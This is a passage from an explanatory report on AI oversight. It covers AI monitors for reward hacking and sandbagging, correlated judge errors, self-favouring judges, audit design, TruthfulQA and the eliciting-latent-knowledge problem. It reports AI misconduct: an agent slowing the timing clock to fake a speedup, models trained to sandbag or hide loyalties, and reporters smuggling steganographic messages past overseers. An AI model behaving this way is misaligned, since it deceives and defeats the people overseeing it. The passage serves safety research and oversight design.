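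The 103 examples of reward hacking came from ordinary runs. METR found no severe sandbagging in ordinary runs, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag and had another model remove mentions of the instruction from Claude's written reasoning. A helper then scored each transcript from 0 to 10 for signs of misconduct. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the best helpers caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

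Hall and Thompson repeated the test a year later in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (2026). They used GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano from the original study and added GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At the same false alarm rate, the strongest models caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. They also tried Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, two other Anthropic models, but both refused to label the transcripts.

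Newer models may have improved so little on sandbagging because the evidence is often missing from the transcript. When METR hid the agent's written reasoning, the helpers caught less sandbagging but about as much reward hacking. Cheating usually shows in the agent's code, but an agent that pretends to be less capable may produce the same work as a weaker model. METR thinks an overseer might have to compare an agent's results across many tasks to detect sandbagging, and that some of it may leave no sign in any transcript.

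Helpers also missed obvious misconduct. One agent, asked to make a program run faster, instead slowed down the clock that timed it. OpenAI's o4-mini read the transcript, scored it 0 and wrote that the agent had not interfered with the timing. In Hall and Thompson's study, though, every model recognised a case in which an agent had rewritten the scoring function to pass all its answers. Real misconduct may be harder to find than these tests suggest, because the models that were told to sandbag often did so obviously, and METR made little effort to get them to hide it well.

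### When bad records are rare

Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are extremely useful for measuring how common misconduct is, but not yet a feasible way to catch nearly every case. This is because false alarms come from the good records, which usually far outnumber the bad ones.

Suppose a company has 100,000 records, of which 1% are bad, and a checker that catches 98% of bad records with a false alarm rate of 5%. It flags 980 of the 1,000 bad records and 4,950 of the 99,000 good ones, or 5,930 records. Only about 17% of the flagged records are bad. If a person spends twenty minutes on each flagged record, the review will take almost 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, and nobody will look at the 20 bad records the checker missed. The table shows how the result depends on the share of bad records.

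| Bad records among the 100,000 | Bad records flagged | Good records flagged | Share of flagged records that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,800 | 4,500 | 69% |
| 1% | 980 | 4,950 | 17% |
| 0.1% | 98 | 4,995 | 2% |

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more bad records. When 1% of records are bad, the false alarm rate must fall to about 1% for half of the flagged records to be bad. Adjusting the threshold may make little difference, because METR found that helpers rarely gave scores between 0 and 10.

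Reviewers can estimate how common misconduct is without sorting the true alarms from the false ones. If a checker flags a share *d* of bad records, a share *f* of good records and a share *q* of all records, then the share of records that are bad is (*q* − *f*)/(*d* − *f*). In the example, this is (0.0593 − 0.05)/(0.98 − 0.05), or 1%.

However, the estimate depends on an accurate false alarm rate. If the true rate were 4.5% instead of 5%, the same 5,930 flags would imply that about 1.5% of the records were bad. If it were 5.5%, they would imply about 0.5%. The same uncertainty matters much less if 20% of the records are bad, because it would shift the estimate by less than half a percentage point. The method therefore suits common faults better than rare ones. For example, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes AI judges that reviewed 8,600 real transcripts for signs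 that coding agents had oversold their success or weakened monitoring. One of its aims is to track whether such behaviour becomes more or less common over time.

### Why a second model may miss the same records

An overseer who worries about missed records could have a second model read everything too. Suppose each of the two checkers misses 20% of the 1,000 bad records. If their mistakes are independent, 40 bad records will get past both. If they miss the same records, all 200 will still get through. Correlation measures this overlap, from 0 when the mistakes are independent to 1 when they always coincide. At a correlation of 0.4, 104 bad records would get past both checkers. Sending a person every record that either model flags also raises the false alarm rate from 5% to as much as 10%.

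Correlations of about this size are realistic. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges. A panel of *k* judges with an average correlation of *ρ* gives as much evidence as *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) independent judges, or 2.18 for this panel. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent mistakes would have produced fewer than one such item. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges had an average correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5 independent ones, even when all ten agreed.

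Voting can even do worse than relying on one good model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested fifteen models on legal questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but an overseer without the answer key would not have known which model to believe. When several models were wrong about a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

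Accurate models agree often simply because they are both right, so researchers need a way to separate this from shared mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure for multiple-choice questions. They first calculate how often two models would pick the same option, using the probability each model gives to every option. They call this the observed agreement, *c*_obs. They then calculate *c*_exp, the agreement expected from two independent models that are equally accurate and spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. The similarity is

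κ = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp)/(1 − *c*_exp).

For example, two independent models that are each 90% accurate on four-option questions will both be right 81% of the time and choose the same wrong option about 0.3% of the time, so their expected agreement is 81.3%. If two models with the same accuracy actually agree 90% of the time, κ is 0.087/0.187, or about 0.46. κ is 0 when two models agree no more often than independent models would, and 1 when they always agree.

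Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions did not seem to account for much of the trend. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more overlap in mistakes among accurate models, and among models that shared a developer or a basic design. If the trend continues, a second model will add less as a check just as people find it harder to spot the mistakes themselves. Both studies used models that are now old, and Goel and colleagues measured only multiple-choice answers, so it is unclear how far the trend applies to long investigations.

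### Models that judge their own kind

Goel and colleagues also found that AI judges favour models similar to themselves. Nine models judged other models' written answers to difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). Judges still scored similar models higher after the researchers accounted for accuracy, but the link was weaker.

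*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model that prefers its own answers to a much weaker model's may be right rather than biased. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) controls for this by comparing how an AI judge ranks its own answer to a medical question with how other AI judges rank the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the others did. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the bias.

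A model can also judge the same work differently depending on where it appears in the conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Each model rated actions either in a fresh conversation or as a follow-up in the conversation where it appeared to have taken them. The models tended to rate the same action as safer or more correct in the follow-up. In one setting, this made a model five times as likely to approve a code change that followed malicious instructions planted in the files.

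The ratings also became less informative when a model rated a code change in the same reply in which it had written it. It rated a working change above a failed one 89% of the time, compared with 99% when it rated them in a fresh conversation. More reasoning before the verdict did not reliably help. Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect, so where the code appears in the conversation seems to matter more than whether the model is told it wrote it.

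This bias was strongest when models rated actions they had just taken, and weak or absent when the actions came from another model or a person. Developers often test checkers on fixed examples from other sources, which Khullar and colleagues warn can make a checker look more reliable than it will be when it reviews its own work. Starting a fresh conversation for each review is an easy precaution, but the reviewing model will still have the same knowledge gaps.

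### Testing the helpers

People can test a helper by giving it cases with a known fault. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released AuditBench, a set of 56 models that they had trained to have hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalties, and not to admit to them when asked. An auditing agent that finds nothing wrong with one of these models has failed the test. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* explains that such tests are hard to run on human auditors because a person who has found the fault cannot take the same test again, and there are too few experts for reliable statistics. An AI auditor can start again with no memory of the answer.

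Good planted cases take a lot of work to write. If a helper catches all of 60 realistic cases, an overseer can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of cases like these. For the same confidence that it misses fewer than 1%, it would have to catch all of about 300. Neither result applies to faults that nobody thought to plant. Developers also have to keep the cases out of training data and replace them as models change, or a helper may learn to recognise the tests.

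With random human audits, nobody has to think of every fault in advance. A person reads a random sample of the records, including some that the helper passed, and compares their own verdicts with the helper's. This can show how often the helper raises false alarms, which is needed to estimate prevalence. But it is a poor way to find rare misses. In the earlier example, the checker passed 94,070 records, 20 of them bad, so a person who reads 300 of the passed records has only about a 6% chance of seeing a bad one. If each record is as long as the Hugging Face transcripts, even 300 are far too many to read.

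An audit may still discourage misconduct that it is unlikely to find. Market Business News' *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* describes an economic model by Joshua Gans and Richard Holden. In the model, occasional random audits can deter every type of agent considered, provided that evidence survives, the agent doesn't know in advance which actions people will check, and its objective includes a strong enough penalty. More frequent audits also give the remaining violators a stronger reason to hide what they do, so a fall in detected violations may not mean that fewer occurred. These results are theoretical, and trained models may not respond to penalties in this way. Keeping records where agents cannot change them would help any later reviewer, but someone has to build and protect that storage.

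A helper from another developer may share fewer blind spots with the subject model. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, two judges that differed only in a random starting point for training had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 between their mistakes, compared with an average of 0.24 for different models, which is still far from independence. Using an outside model also means paying for it and perhaps letting a competitor's system read confidential records. The model may refuse, as two of Anthropic's did in Hall and Thompson's study.

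Outside researchers can examine the monitoring system itself. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks in the summer of 2026. The two researchers found several weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has since fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but neither METR nor Redwood Research has verified this.

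### The agent's account of its own work

Human reviewers can also lose their independence. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* covers an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI. They found that when an agent submits code with an explanation, reviewers tend to anchor on the explanation and accept the agent's stated intent. The agent's code and tests also become part of what people later use to judge what is normal. If the agent consistently overlooks a kind of fault, the tests it writes will miss it too.

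These conclusions come from applying safety methods used in aviation and nuclear power to the companies' public documents, not from an experiment with reviewers. But they fit what Jain and colleagues found when raters saw an AI's reasoning and verdict together. A reviewer could read the code and form a view before reading the agent's explanation, though this would take longer. At current volumes, reviewers could do this for only a few changes. OpenAI uses a model to check about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, usually half an hour later. People at Anthropic read roughly thirty summaries a week.

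### Examining the people

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which test whether the people responsible for AI-written work understand it. Independent auditors choose an important piece of research or development, such as an experiment or a change to how a company trains its models. They study it and then question the people who directed it. Those people have to explain the work without AI assistance. Together they have to understand all the key aspects, but no one person needs to know everything.

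The team must thoroughly understand the design, what the code does and how they produced it, but they need only be familiar with the main findings and the analysis behind them. They do not have to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour beyond what the industry currently understands. If the team fails, they must stop developing that piece of work, and any release that depends on it, until they have fixed the problem. They can appeal. After repeated failures, the company may withdraw earlier releases and suspend the unit's permission to release anything.

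Bodkin and colleagues expect that auditing only a sample will detect widespread failures with "modest process overhead". If one audit takes ten person-days, auditing one piece of work in twenty would add an average of half a person-day to each. Failed audits may be a larger burden, since a company would have to delay work while its competitors carried on. Auditors also need enough expertise to question specialists, and enough access and independence to report failures the company would rather not hear about.

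A team could pass the audit and still have missed a fault in the code. Its members may also have learned about the work from an AI's explanation and picked up any mistakes in it. But the audit makes it harder for people to approve work they have never tried to understand. Bodkin and colleagues cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library understood it less well. They also cite older research in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully, and they expect the prospect of an audit to have a similar effect. Their own data, from leading open-source AI projects, show that people write fewer review comments per line as the amount of code grows. This is evidence of the problem, but it does not yet show whether audits would solve it.

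## Why might a model trained to imitate human answers not tell the truth?

An overseer who cannot review a model's work might ask the model about it. For example, an engineer could ask whether new login code lets anyone in without a password, and the model that wrote the code may well have the information to answer correctly. But its answer depends on what its training rewarded, and imitation training rewards the answer a person would give, even when that person would be mistaken.

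Suppose 70% of the texts that describe what happens after someone smashes a mirror mention seven years of bad luck, and 30% mention only broken glass. By the logarithmic measure from the first section, a model that gives these endings probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average error of about 0.61, the lowest possible. A model that gives the broken glass a probability of 0.99 has an average error of about 3.2. Training would therefore push the more truthful model towards the superstition.

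In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) used the term "imitative falsehoods" for false answers that are likely given the text a model learned from. To measure these, they wrote 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a common misconception. GPT-3 replied that coughing can help stop a heart attack, and that all artificial intelligences currently follow the Three Laws of Robotics, which come from science fiction.

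The best model, a version of GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, avoided false statements on 58% of the questions. A person with internet access did so on 94% of a sample of 250. "No comment" counted as truthful, so a model could have scored 100% by refusing every question. 21% of this model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's.

Larger models were generally less truthful. The smallest version of GPT-3 answered the mirror question with a remark about glass reflecting light, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. The way the questions were chosen might have caused this pattern, because Lin and colleagues had tried more than half of them on the largest GPT-3 and dropped any that it consistently got right. They therefore changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and larger models did better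 on these versions. A different family of models, which had not been used to choose the questions, also became less truthful with size. Both results suggest that many of the false answers were imitative.

### What became of the benchmark

The trend with size has since reversed. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, a 2025 update from the team behind the benchmark, found that the most capable models often scored highest and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human level. Even models trained only to predict text seemed to improve with size. Further training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, raised scores substantially, and developers may have targeted TruthfulQA or similar questions in that training.

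The multiple-choice versions also have a flaw, which is that simple methods can often pick the right option without seeing the question. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a few simple rules could do this 79.6% of the time. The benchmark's creators replaced this version with one that has two options per question, but the new version has the same flaw. In *Judging by the Cover* (2026), a classifier that used only six surface features of an answer, such as its length and whether it begins with a word like "No", was right 68.9% of the time. True answers opened with a negation 25% of the time and false ones only 6% of the time. Removing about 40% of the pairs lowered the classifier's accuracy to 52.2%, close to chance.

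A high score on TruthfulQA today mostly shows that a model no longer repeats well-known misconceptions. The people who wrote the questions knew the right answers, so the benchmark can't show how a model responds to questions that it could answer correctly but its trainers could not.

### Three reasons for a false answer

A model may not know the answer. When Lin and colleagues asked GPT-3 for 1,241 × 123, it gave 14,812 instead of 152,643. It made this mistake because it had not learned multiplication properly, not because it was repeating a common misconception. A larger model or more training should help.

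A model may also repeat a common error even when it can produce the right answer. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) gives the hypothetical example of asking the model that predicted bad luck whether broken mirrors really cause it. The model might well reply that this is just a superstition, because texts that raise the question usually continue that way. Changing the wording or training on truthful answers can bring out the right answer in such cases.

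A model trained on truthful answers can still learn to give the answer the questioner would believe, even when it has the information to give the correct one. Suppose developers train a model on 1,000 questions that people have answered, and the people got ten wrong. A model that always gives the correct answer will match 990 of the people's answers. A model that predicts what these people believe will match all 1,000, so training favours it. If the people had made no mistakes, both models would match every answer, and the developers couldn't tell from the answers which one they had.

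The two models behave differently when people would get the answer wrong. If engineers would overlook a security hole in the login code, the model that predicts their beliefs will answer that the code is safe. Rewording the question won't help, because the engineers' belief doesn't depend on how they ask.

### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train a model to report what it knows in such cases. They wrote their report, *Eliciting latent knowledge*, at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded. Their example is a vault that protects a diamond with machinery too complicated for people to operate. An AI system runs the machinery as follows.

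1. Developers train a predictor. It receives footage from the vault's camera and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next.
2. A search program tries many series of actions and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.
3. Some videos look good although the diamond is gone. For example, the actions may have replaced it with a fake or put a picture in front of the camera.
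4. To predict such a video correctly, the predictor must take the tampering into account somewhere in its calculation. It therefore has latent knowledge that the video doesn't reveal.
5. The developers add a reporter, which reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?"
6. They train the reporter on scenes that people can label with confidence. Then they use it on scenes that people can't follow.

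The developers want the reporter to be a direct translator, which says what the predictor's internal state implies is true. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, a direct translator would find the points occupied by the diamond and check whether they are inside the vault. But the developers might instead get a human simulator, which uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would conclude, and gives that as its answer.

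The table shows how each reporter would answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?"

| What happens | What the camera shows | Can people label it correctly? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes the diamond in full view | An empty pedestal | Yes | No | No |
| A robber tapes a photograph over the lens, leaving its edges visible, and takes the diamond | An obvious photograph | Yes | No | No |
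| A robber replaces the camera feed with a perfect fake and takes the diamond | The diamond | No | No | Yes |

Adding examples of tampering to the training data does not separate the two reporters if people can see the tampering. The reporters differ only in the last row, and the developers can't train on that case because they would label it wrongly.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved that a training method that uses only feedback on a model's behaviour cannot guarantee an honest model, even if all the feedback is correct. The method may instead produce a model that simulates the evaluator. In one of their examples, a model answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Developers can check its answers about the measurements, but they have no record of sunshine, so they cannot base a reward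 on whether the sun shone. The theorem does not show how often training would go wrong.

### Why the simulator may be easier to learn

When two reporters fit the labels equally well, training will tend to find whichever is easier to reach. At first sight, that should be the direct translator. The predictor has already computed the diamond's location, so the translator only has to look it up, whereas the simulator has to reproduce a person's whole line of reasoning.

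But the simulator doesn't get more complicated when the predictor does. It needs the predicted video and a description of how people think, and that description is the same for every predictor. The translator has to find each human concept inside the predictor, which may become harder as predictors grow. If a predictor represented the world as atoms, its translator would need to specify which arrangements of atoms count as a diamond, a wall or a person.

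A reporter built from a language model may learn to simulate a human more easily, because it has already learned to predict what people write. Christiano and colleagues worry that as models surpass people, it will become less clear whether they are stating their own beliefs or predicting what a person would say.

They looked for ways to favour the translator through a kind of game. One player, the builder, proposes a training method. The other, the breaker, describes a world in which the method would produce a reporter that gives a plainly false answer despite knowing better. This world has to be possible, but it doesn't have to be likely. If the breaker succeeds, the builder has to propose another method.

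### Better labels

One proposal is to get labels from a trusted person who operates the vault, tries to fool observers watching the video, and then says what really happened. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, but the observers check only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and conclude that the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulated these observers would give the wrong answer, and training on the operator's label would correct it.

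The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a more careful observer, one who checks for all hundred weaknesses. This reporter would match every label the operator gave but would still miss an attack that relied on physics no person understands.

The builder could then use AI to improve people's understanding of physics. Critics and debates, described earlier, are meant to provide this sort of help. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these methods work perfectly, and that honest assistants run experiments, explain the results and answer questions. People would then label the training scenes using everything they had learned.

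Even so, training might find knowledge faster than scientists can explain it, even with AI help. The predictor learns through millions of small adjustments to its weights that nobody has to understand, while scientists have to learn through steps they understand. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could also explain why each protein takes its shape. The second model might cost far more to train.

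ARC wants a method that adds only a little to the cost of training the predictor, so that careful developers can keep up with careless ones. Within that budget, people might not learn everything the predictor has learned. A reporter could then match all their labels by simulating these better-informed people, and would still fail to report any tampering they did not understand.

AI assistance can still help despite this reply. As people understand more, the simulator gives false answers in fewer situations, which may be enough for a developer who can accept some risk. But assistance doesn't guarantee true answers, and the remaining false ones would concern the subjects people understand least.

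### Judging hypotheses instead of answers

If training finds knowledge faster than science does, people could try to use training to find knowledge. This is the idea behind imitative generalization, which Christiano proposed and Barnes later explained in more detail. People judge hypotheses about how the world works instead of labelling answers to difficult questions.

1. A search program proposes a hypothesis, *z*, in a form people can use.
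2. People estimate how plausible *z* is before seeing whether it fits the data. This gives a probability *P*(*z*).
3. People use *z* to predict the label of each training example. A model can learn to imitate them, since there will be far too many hypotheses for them to try.
4. The program looks for the hypothesis with the highest value of ln *P*(*z*) plus the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that people gave to the correct labels.
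5. People use the winning hypothesis to answer new questions.

Suppose the task is to recognise pneumonia in X-rays, given 100 labelled images from one hospital. The hospital used a separate machine for its pneumonia patients, which leaves a small mark in the corner of each image it takes. One hypothesis is that the mark indicates pneumonia, and another is that cloudy patches in the lungs do. The table compares the two hypotheses using invented numbers.

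| Hypothesis | Plausibility, *P*(*z*) | Probability given to each correct label | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark in the corner | 0.000001 | 0.99 | −13.8 − 1.0 = −14.8 |
| Cloudy patches | 0.1 | 0.95 | −2.3 − 5.1 = −7.4 |

The machine's mark fits the labels better than the cloudy patches do, so a network trained on those labels in the ordinary way might rely on the mark and fail at other hospitals. Imitative generalization selects the cloudy-patch hypothesis because people know that a mark from a machine can't be a symptom. Doctors can then apply that hypothesis to images from anywhere.

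For the vault, the hypothesis would have to contain as much knowledge as the predictor. It might be too long for anyone to read, so people would need AI help to use it. Christiano and colleagues set this problem aside and describe one they think is more fundamental, which is that the hypothesis that predicts best may not contain any of the concepts people care about. It might be a set of equations for particles that correctly predicts every frame of video but has no term for a diamond.

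Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch, where an ontology is the set of concepts someone uses to describe the world. They compare it to receiving the code for a simulation of our universe from aliens. People could run the code and watch themselves walk around, but they would still have to work out which parts of it corresponded to familiar objects. Christiano and colleagues think the right match might be obvious once somebody found it. But they don't know how to describe the process of recognising it, so the developers would still have to look for a direct translator.

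### Penalties on complexity and computation

Other proposals leave both reporters fitting the labels and try to make training penalise the simulator more. Developers often train a network to minimise *L* + *λC*, where *L* is the error on the labels, *C* measures a property to be penalised, such as complexity, and *λ* sets the weight of the penalty. If two reporters have the same *L*, training favours the one with the lower *C*.

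Suppose the simulator needs ten million numbers to describe human reasoning and the direct translator needs one million. A penalty on complexity will then favour the translator. With a much larger predictor, the translator might need fifty million, and the same penalty would favour the simulator. Christiano and colleagues admit that their example, a predictor that works with low-level physics, is unrealistic. But a developer relying on this penalty would still need to know which reporter was simpler for the actual model.

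Penalising computation time looks more promising. A simulator has to reproduce a person's reasoning about each question, while a translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, and the time saved may grow as the predictor does. But if information about the diamond is spread across trillions of variables, reading it takes a long time, and simulating a person might be faster unless the training questions require the person to reason very hard. ARC could not rule out that someone might design questions hard enough to give the translator a lasting advantage.

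Developers could also penalise reporters that rely on results from late in the predictor's calculation. A direct translator can answer once the predictor has calculated that a robber will take the diamond, while the simulator needs the prediction of what the camera will show, which the predictor produces last.

The breaker replies with a case in which a robber first tampers with the camera, then steals the diamond only if nobody will notice. Once the predictor has computed that the tampering will succeed, it can predict that people will believe the diamond is safe, but it may not yet have predicted whether the theft will happen. A reporter that needs only the prediction of what people will believe can then finish before an honest one.

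### Consistency checks

A single false answer may look reasonable on its own but odd next to others. Suppose a robber blocks the camera with a screen showing a film of the untouched vault. Putting up the screen takes a second on the first attempt, and each later attempt takes half as long as the one before. Eventually the screen goes up between two frames of the video, so nobody can see it happen.

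A direct translator gives nearly the same account of each attempt. A human simulator reports a theft every time until the screen moves too fast to see, and then suddenly says that the diamond is safe. Sam Marks won a prize from ARC for suggesting a penalty on reporters whose answers change a lot when the world changes only a little.

To apply the penalty, developers need to tell whether two situations are similar without understanding the predictor. They could compare the predictor's activations, but similar activations may represent very different situations. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives the example of a predictor that stores its beliefs as sentences. Inserting "not" barely changes a sentence but reverses its meaning, so an honest reporter would have to change its answer abruptly.

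Another weakness of consistency checks in general is that a reporter can learn to pass them. It could work out which set of answers would look consistent to people, and give those. Christiano and colleagues suspect that such a strategy always exists, since otherwise consistency alone would determine the truth. They are less sure that it would take less computation than answering honestly. If a reporter had to consider thousands of other questions before each false answer, telling the truth might be easier.

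### A reporter that helps another AI

In early 2022, ARC offered prizes for new ideas. It received 197 proposals, awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and gave 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. A proposal could win without solving the problem, as long as it survived the counterexamples ARC had already listed, so that defeating it required a new one.

Several winners suggested training the reporter to be useful to a second AI, which would use the reporter's answers for some other task, most commonly guessing the predictor's activations. The reporter would be rewarded when its answers helped. In the table above, the human simulator answers "yes" both when nobody breaks in and when the robber fakes the camera feed, so the second AI can't tell from the answer which of these happened. A direct translator gives different answers in the two cases, so it should get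 more reward.

But a reporter can pass information to the second AI without telling people the truth. It might output "Yes" when the feed is real and "Yes, it is" when the feed is fake. People would take both answers to mean the same thing, but the second AI could learn the difference. Hiding a message in innocent-looking text like this is called steganography. ARC thought this trick would almost always be available, so it gave only an honourable mention to proposals that the trick could defeat.

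Limiting the reporter to "yes" or "no" removes that channel but leaves a subtler one. The reporter can encode a message in its answers about facts that people can't check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Ten freely chosen answers can encode any of 1,024 messages. Developers could ask only about the vault and require the answers to be consistent, but whenever tampering is possible, the video will leave some relevant facts unsettled, and the reporter can choose its answers about those.

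It isn't clear that a reporter could do this efficiently while keeping its whole story consistent. ARC regarded the claim that it could as a substantial extra assumption about how badly things could go, and awarded prizes to the proposals that forced the breaker to make that assumption. These proposals made it harder for a reporter to work as a simulator, but did not rule it out.

### Does the worst case matter?

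These counterexamples may not describe how real networks train. They often picture the predictor as a Bayes net, a diagram of variables in which arrows show what depends on what, while real networks are much messier. Many also need several unlucky conditions at once, which may include an enormous predictor, a human simulator that takes little compute to run, and tampering that leaves no trace. The Alignment Research Center itself wrote in its contest announcement, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, that such situations "may or may not come up in practice".

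The owner of a real vault would also install more cameras and protect them better. ARC doesn't object to this, but it doesn't want people to depend on continually adding sensors faster than a powerful AI can find ways around them.

Perhaps the most hopeful objection is that models may learn human concepts naturally. A language model learns from text about diamonds, cameras and thefts, and concepts that help people predict the world should also help a model. If a model has a simple internal representation of whether the diamond is in the vault, the direct translator is short, and even a mild penalty on complexity might favour it. Christiano and colleagues accept that current models may mostly use human concepts, but note that researchers can recognise only some of what happens inside these models, and that models may become stranger as they surpass people.

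Some researchers also expect honesty to last if it starts early. One group of prize-winning proposals in the contest would train a series of reporters alongside increasingly capable predictors, in small steps. The first predictor would be simple enough for direct translation to be the easiest option, and after that, staying honest might always take less change than becoming a simulator. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that gradually adopts a completely new way of representing the world. The reporter then has to learn to read the new representation from scratch, and adding a simulator might be easier.

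ARC's main reply to all these objections is that a method that works on models at human level may stop working soon after models pass that level, possibly with little warning, and there might not be time to develop another. Christiano and colleagues therefore want a method that works however capable models become and whatever they learn. They also argue that working on paper is efficient, because they can reject many ideas in the time it would take to test one experimentally. If no complete solution exists, experimenters can still use the counterexamples to decide which failures to look for.

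This is a good reason to study the worst case, but the counterexamples are weak evidence about what any particular model does. Showing that a human simulator could fit the training data is much easier than showing that training would produce one. Experiments on whether honesty carries over from easy questions to hard ones give more direct evidence about what training produces.

In December 2021, ARC's Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution is possible at about 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. ARC has since turned to calculating networks' behavior from their weights. Friedl and colleagues' theorem supports ARC's suspicion during the contest that better training data alone would not be enough. To get a guarantee, developers would have to use something other than the model's answers, such as its internal calculation.

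## Does honesty on questions people can check carry over to questions they cannot?

Researchers can't grade a model's honesty on questions that nobody can answer, so they build cases where they have the right answers and the supervisor does not, as in sandwiching. The supervisor may be a person, a weaker model, or a set of labels for easy questions only.

Such a test can distinguish a human simulator from a direct translator only if it includes questions that people would get wrong. Many experiments on this subject include no such questions.

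### Models trained to be wrong on cue

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) used eight language models and twelve sets of questions to train 96 models that answer correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt and make systematic mistakes when the name Bob appears. In the addition questions, Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high, so the model should answer "False" to 23 + 45 = 78 for Alice and "True" for Bob.

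The researchers then tried to read the right answer from the model's activations with a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by its own weight and adds the results to give a score. They trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The truth and the answer the model is about to give are the same on Alice's questions but differ on Bob's, so a probe trained on Alice's questions could learn to track either.

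Mallen and colleagues measured the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Probes trained to predict Bob's answers reached 0.53 when graded against the truth, and probes trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts reached 0.87. The best method for transferring from Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones reached 0.79, closing 75% of the gap between 0.53 and 0.87. It closed 89% of the gap when the test questions were no harder than the training questions.

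Success depended on which layer of the network the probe used. Probes on the middle layers mostly kept tracking the truth when Bob appeared, while some on later layers switched to predicting Bob's answer. Success also varied by subject, and the method that did best overall recovered only 40% of the gap on science exam questions.

An overseer might also settle for a warning that an answer is unreliable. Mallen and colleagues recorded the usual pattern of probe scores across all layers on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far each new question differed from it. This detector separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of about 0.95, although it had never seen an example of Bob. For the engineer with the login code, such a warning could show which of the model's assurances to distrust, though it would not reveal the security hole.

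These results show that a model can represent the right answer while giving a wrong one, and that a probe trained on easy cases can often find it. But every model was trained on the right answers in Alice's prompts, and nobody could provide those for questions beyond human knowledge. Bob's mistakes also follow artificial rules. The probes could have learned to track the answer the model was about to give, but mostly didn't. The results leave open whether the probes would also avoid tracking what a person would believe, because the experiment did not particularly encourage the models to compute that.

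### Looking for truth without labels

Probes like these need correct labels for at least some questions. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to train a probe without labels. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

1. Take a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it out twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No".
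2. Run the model on both texts and record its activations.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. This removes most of the difference that comes from the word itself.
4. Train a probe that turns each set of activations into a probability that the text is true. Call these *p*₊ for the "Yes" text and *p*₋ for the "No" text.

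Training adjusts the probe to minimise the following loss, averaged over all the questions:

(*p*₊ − (1 − *p*₋))² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalises the probe unless one of the probabilities is close to zero. The table shows the loss for some invented values.

| *p*₊ ("Yes" is true) | *p*₋ ("No" is true) | Loss |
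|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.01 |

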